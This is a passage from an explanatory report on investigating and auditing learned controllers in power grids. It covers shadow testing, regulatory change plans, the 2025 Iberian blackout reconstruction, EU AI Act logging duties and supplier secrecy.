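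The next step is shadow running, in which the new version receives live inputs while the old one stays in control. A voltage controller that acts every five minutes makes 8,640 decisions in 30 days. If the versions differ on 1 per cent of them, engineers have about 86 cases to examine. However, the new version's commands are not carried out, so shadow running does not test their effects. Engineers also need to run the new version in a closed-loop simulation, then at a few sites where they can quickly restore the old one.

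All this assumes the model is frozen between approvals, as EASA requires. Each retraining restarts the count of failure-free hours, which is a reason to retrain less often.

As a compromise, a regulator can approve a plan for future changes in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of medical devices submit such a plan with the original product, and later changes that follow it need no new application. A plan for the voltage controller might allow monthly retraining on recent data if the inputs and possible actions stay the same, the new version passes the whole regression set, and it differs from the previous version in at most 1 per cent of cases. After 12 updates, though, the controller could differ from the original in as many as 12 per cent of cases, so the plan should also limit the total difference from the version that the regulator examined.

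### Reconstructing the Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power in Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years. To find the causes, ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts led by people from two unaffected operators. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), the panel published its account of the facts in October 2025 and its final report in March 2026.

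The blackout involved reactive power, which moves back and forth between the grid and its equipment without doing useful work. Absorbing it lowers the voltage. Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. When one disconnected, the grid lost that absorption and the voltage rose, which caused others to disconnect.

The table combines the main events from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) and Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), the Spanish grid operator's own account.

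| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | Voltage and power flows begin to oscillate about every 1.7 seconds |
| 12:19 | A slower oscillation begins; the measures that damp it also raise the voltage |
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to climb across the grid |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer in Granada trips, removing 355 megawatts (MW) |
| 12:33:16 | Plants in Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Plants in five provinces disconnect, removing 928 MW |
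| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The Spanish grid collapses |

Red Eléctrica reconstructed the sequence of events from relay recordings, control-room readings and data from phasor measurement units, which sample voltage and current many times a second. In Granada, the voltage where the plants joined the transmission grid was below 418 kilovolts (kV) before they disconnected. Spanish rules require plants to stay connected at 440 kV for at least an hour, so Red Eléctrica judged the disconnection incorrect. It inferred that the transformer had adjusted too slowly, leaving the voltage too high only on the plants' side.

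Investigators can also look for missing events by checking how fast the grid's frequency fell, since it falls faster when more generation is lost. Red Eléctrica had identified 834 MW of losses in one 650-millisecond period, but the fall in frequency suggested a loss of about 1,150 MW. ENTSO-E later put that group of trips at 928 MW, which is about 220 MW below the estimate.

The investigators had more trouble explaining the 12:03 oscillation. Red Eléctrica traced it to a solar plant in Badajoz without seeing the plant's control logic, because neighbouring plants did not oscillate and grid conditions at the connection were acceptable. Red Eléctrica suspected a fault in the plant's internal controls but left the owner to clarify this.

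Red Eléctrica, which had an interest in the outcome, placed much of the blame on generators in its report. ENTSO-E's panel partly agreed, finding that many protection settings departed from the requirements or did not suit the system's needs. But the panel found no single root cause, and the factors it listed also include shunt reactors, devices that absorb reactive power, which Red Eléctrica's staff switched by hand.

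### The missing records

The Spanish government's committee had to ask companies for data, and they answered voluntarily. It sent 111 letters containing 770 requests, according to its *Non-confidential version of the report of the committee* (2025). Most companies cooperated, but some plants lacked the necessary recording equipment. ENTSO-E's panel also had difficulty getting data. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that data from Portugal and France arrived in good time, but some Spanish data were still missing when the panel wrote its first report.

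Investigators could not fill some gaps in the evidence. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel as saying it could not identify why some generators had tripped before the blackout, because their owners had no fault recordings. The panel was also unsure of the exact order of events, because the clocks were not all synchronized closely enough. Red Eléctrica lists two groups of disconnections 27 milliseconds apart, and a clock error of 50 milliseconds could reverse their order. The panel also could not directly observe generators below 1 MW, such as household solar panels, and had to estimate how much of their output was lost from changes in demand.

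### A learned controller in the chain

None of the causes on the panel's list involves a learned controller, so this example is hypothetical. At 12:32, about 58 per cent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected, and operators did not have time to switch in the rest by hand. Suppose a learned controller had been switching the reactors instead and had left the same share unused. Investigators can interview operators and read their procedures, but they would need answers to different questions about the controller.

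| Question | Record needed |
|---|---|
| Which version was running, and what had the last retraining changed? | Checksum, change records and a copy of the previous version |
| Which voltages did it receive, and how old were they? | Input log with synchronised times |
| Does the same version make the same choice again? | Weights, inputs and matching software |
| Had it been trained on a fast voltage rise just after an oscillation? | Training data or simulator |
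| Did its reward discourage switching? | Reward formula |
| Would earlier switching have prevented the collapse? | Runnable copy and an accurate grid model |

Designers might penalise a controller for each switching operation to reduce wear. Operators had disconnected reactors during the oscillations, when the voltage was low, and a controller trained with that penalty might wait to see whether the later rise would last before reconnecting them. At one substation the voltage rose from 413 to 428 kV in 57 seconds, according to the Spanish government, so waiting would have been dangerous. Investigators could test whether the penalty caused the delay by retraining the controller with a smaller one and replaying the event. They could also rerun the original controller thousands of times with slightly different inputs, which they can't do with a human operator.

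Learned protection at the solar plants would be harder to investigate. Investigators can compare a relay's setting with the 440 kV rule, but a neural network that controls disconnection may have no such setting. They would have to run it over many voltages and durations to find out when it trips. If the owner had kept only a list of trips and had since retrained the neural network, investigators could not test the version that was in use during the failure.

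### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act classes AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) points out that not every AI system in a listed sector is high-risk. The Act's preamble describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect people, property or the infrastructure itself but are not needed for it to function. A learned monitor that detects dangerous overloads would probably be a safety component, but an ordinary demand forecaster probably would not. A voltage controller is harder to classify, because it protects equipment but the grid cannot run without voltage control.

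The EU AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to document the design, training data and tests, and to keep the documents for ten years. The system must record events automatically, and suppliers and operators must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Act does not require logs from infrastructure systems to be detailed enough to replay a decision. Six months may also be too short if a fault is discovered late, as ERCOT's pricing errors sometimes were.

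Under the Act, a supplier must inform the authorities after a serious incident before altering the system in any way that could affect the search for causes. If a supplier planned and assessed a change in advance, retraining under that plan needs no new assessment because it does not count as a substantial modification. Suppliers of infrastructure systems generally carry out these assessments themselves, so the plan may get no outside review before use.

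The high-risk rules were to apply from 2 August 2026, but six days before that date an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. According to the law firm DLA Piper, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to safety components of products already under EU product law. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the delay is partly meant to give companies the standards and guidelines before they have to comply. Aircraft fall under separate aviation rules, which EASA is drafting.

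### Guidance for operational technology

In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate, issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). It gives advice on using AI in operational technology, the hardware and software that controls physical equipment. The American Hospital Association (2025) summarises its four principles: understand the risks, assess the business case and data security, set up governance and assurance, and build safety and security practices into the systems.

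CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate warn that a model can drift, fitting the plant less well over time, and that AI can lead to a safety process being bypassed. An auditor could check for drift by comparing the model's error each month with its error at approval, and for bypasses by matching each command in the log to the check that should have come before it. The guidance is voluntary, so a utility that wants its supplier to keep these records has to require them in the contract.

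### Supplier secrecy

An auditor's methods depend on what the supplier will share. An auditor who can only run the model can test it and replay its decisions. Most verifiers that prove properties of networks also need the weights, and tracing a fault to its origin usually requires the training data. If the supplier runs the model on its own computers, it may replace the version involved in a failure before an investigator asks for that version.

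The Iberian investigation shows that secrecy can slow even a legally mandated inquiry. A month after the blackout, ENTSO-E's *Data Collection for the investigation of the 28 April 2025 Iberian Blackout* (2025) asked the Spanish government for help because companies, citing confidentiality, were reluctant to share data. The government's committee asked 67 parties for permission to publish their data, and only one agreed. The published report therefore blacks out the names of many plants, and outside engineers cannot fully check its findings about them.

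Some secrecy is justified because attackers could use a controller's weights to search for inputs that make it fail, and training data may reveal weak points in a grid. These risks are reasons to restrict publication, but an auditor can work under a confidentiality agreement. Under the AI Act, authorities can demand documents and training data, and in narrower circumstances source code, and they must protect trade secrets. A utility that buys a controller does not get the same right of access, but it can require the supplier to deposit a sealed copy of every version with a third party. Before accepting the controller, the utility can test whether someone other than the supplier can use that copy to replay a logged decision.
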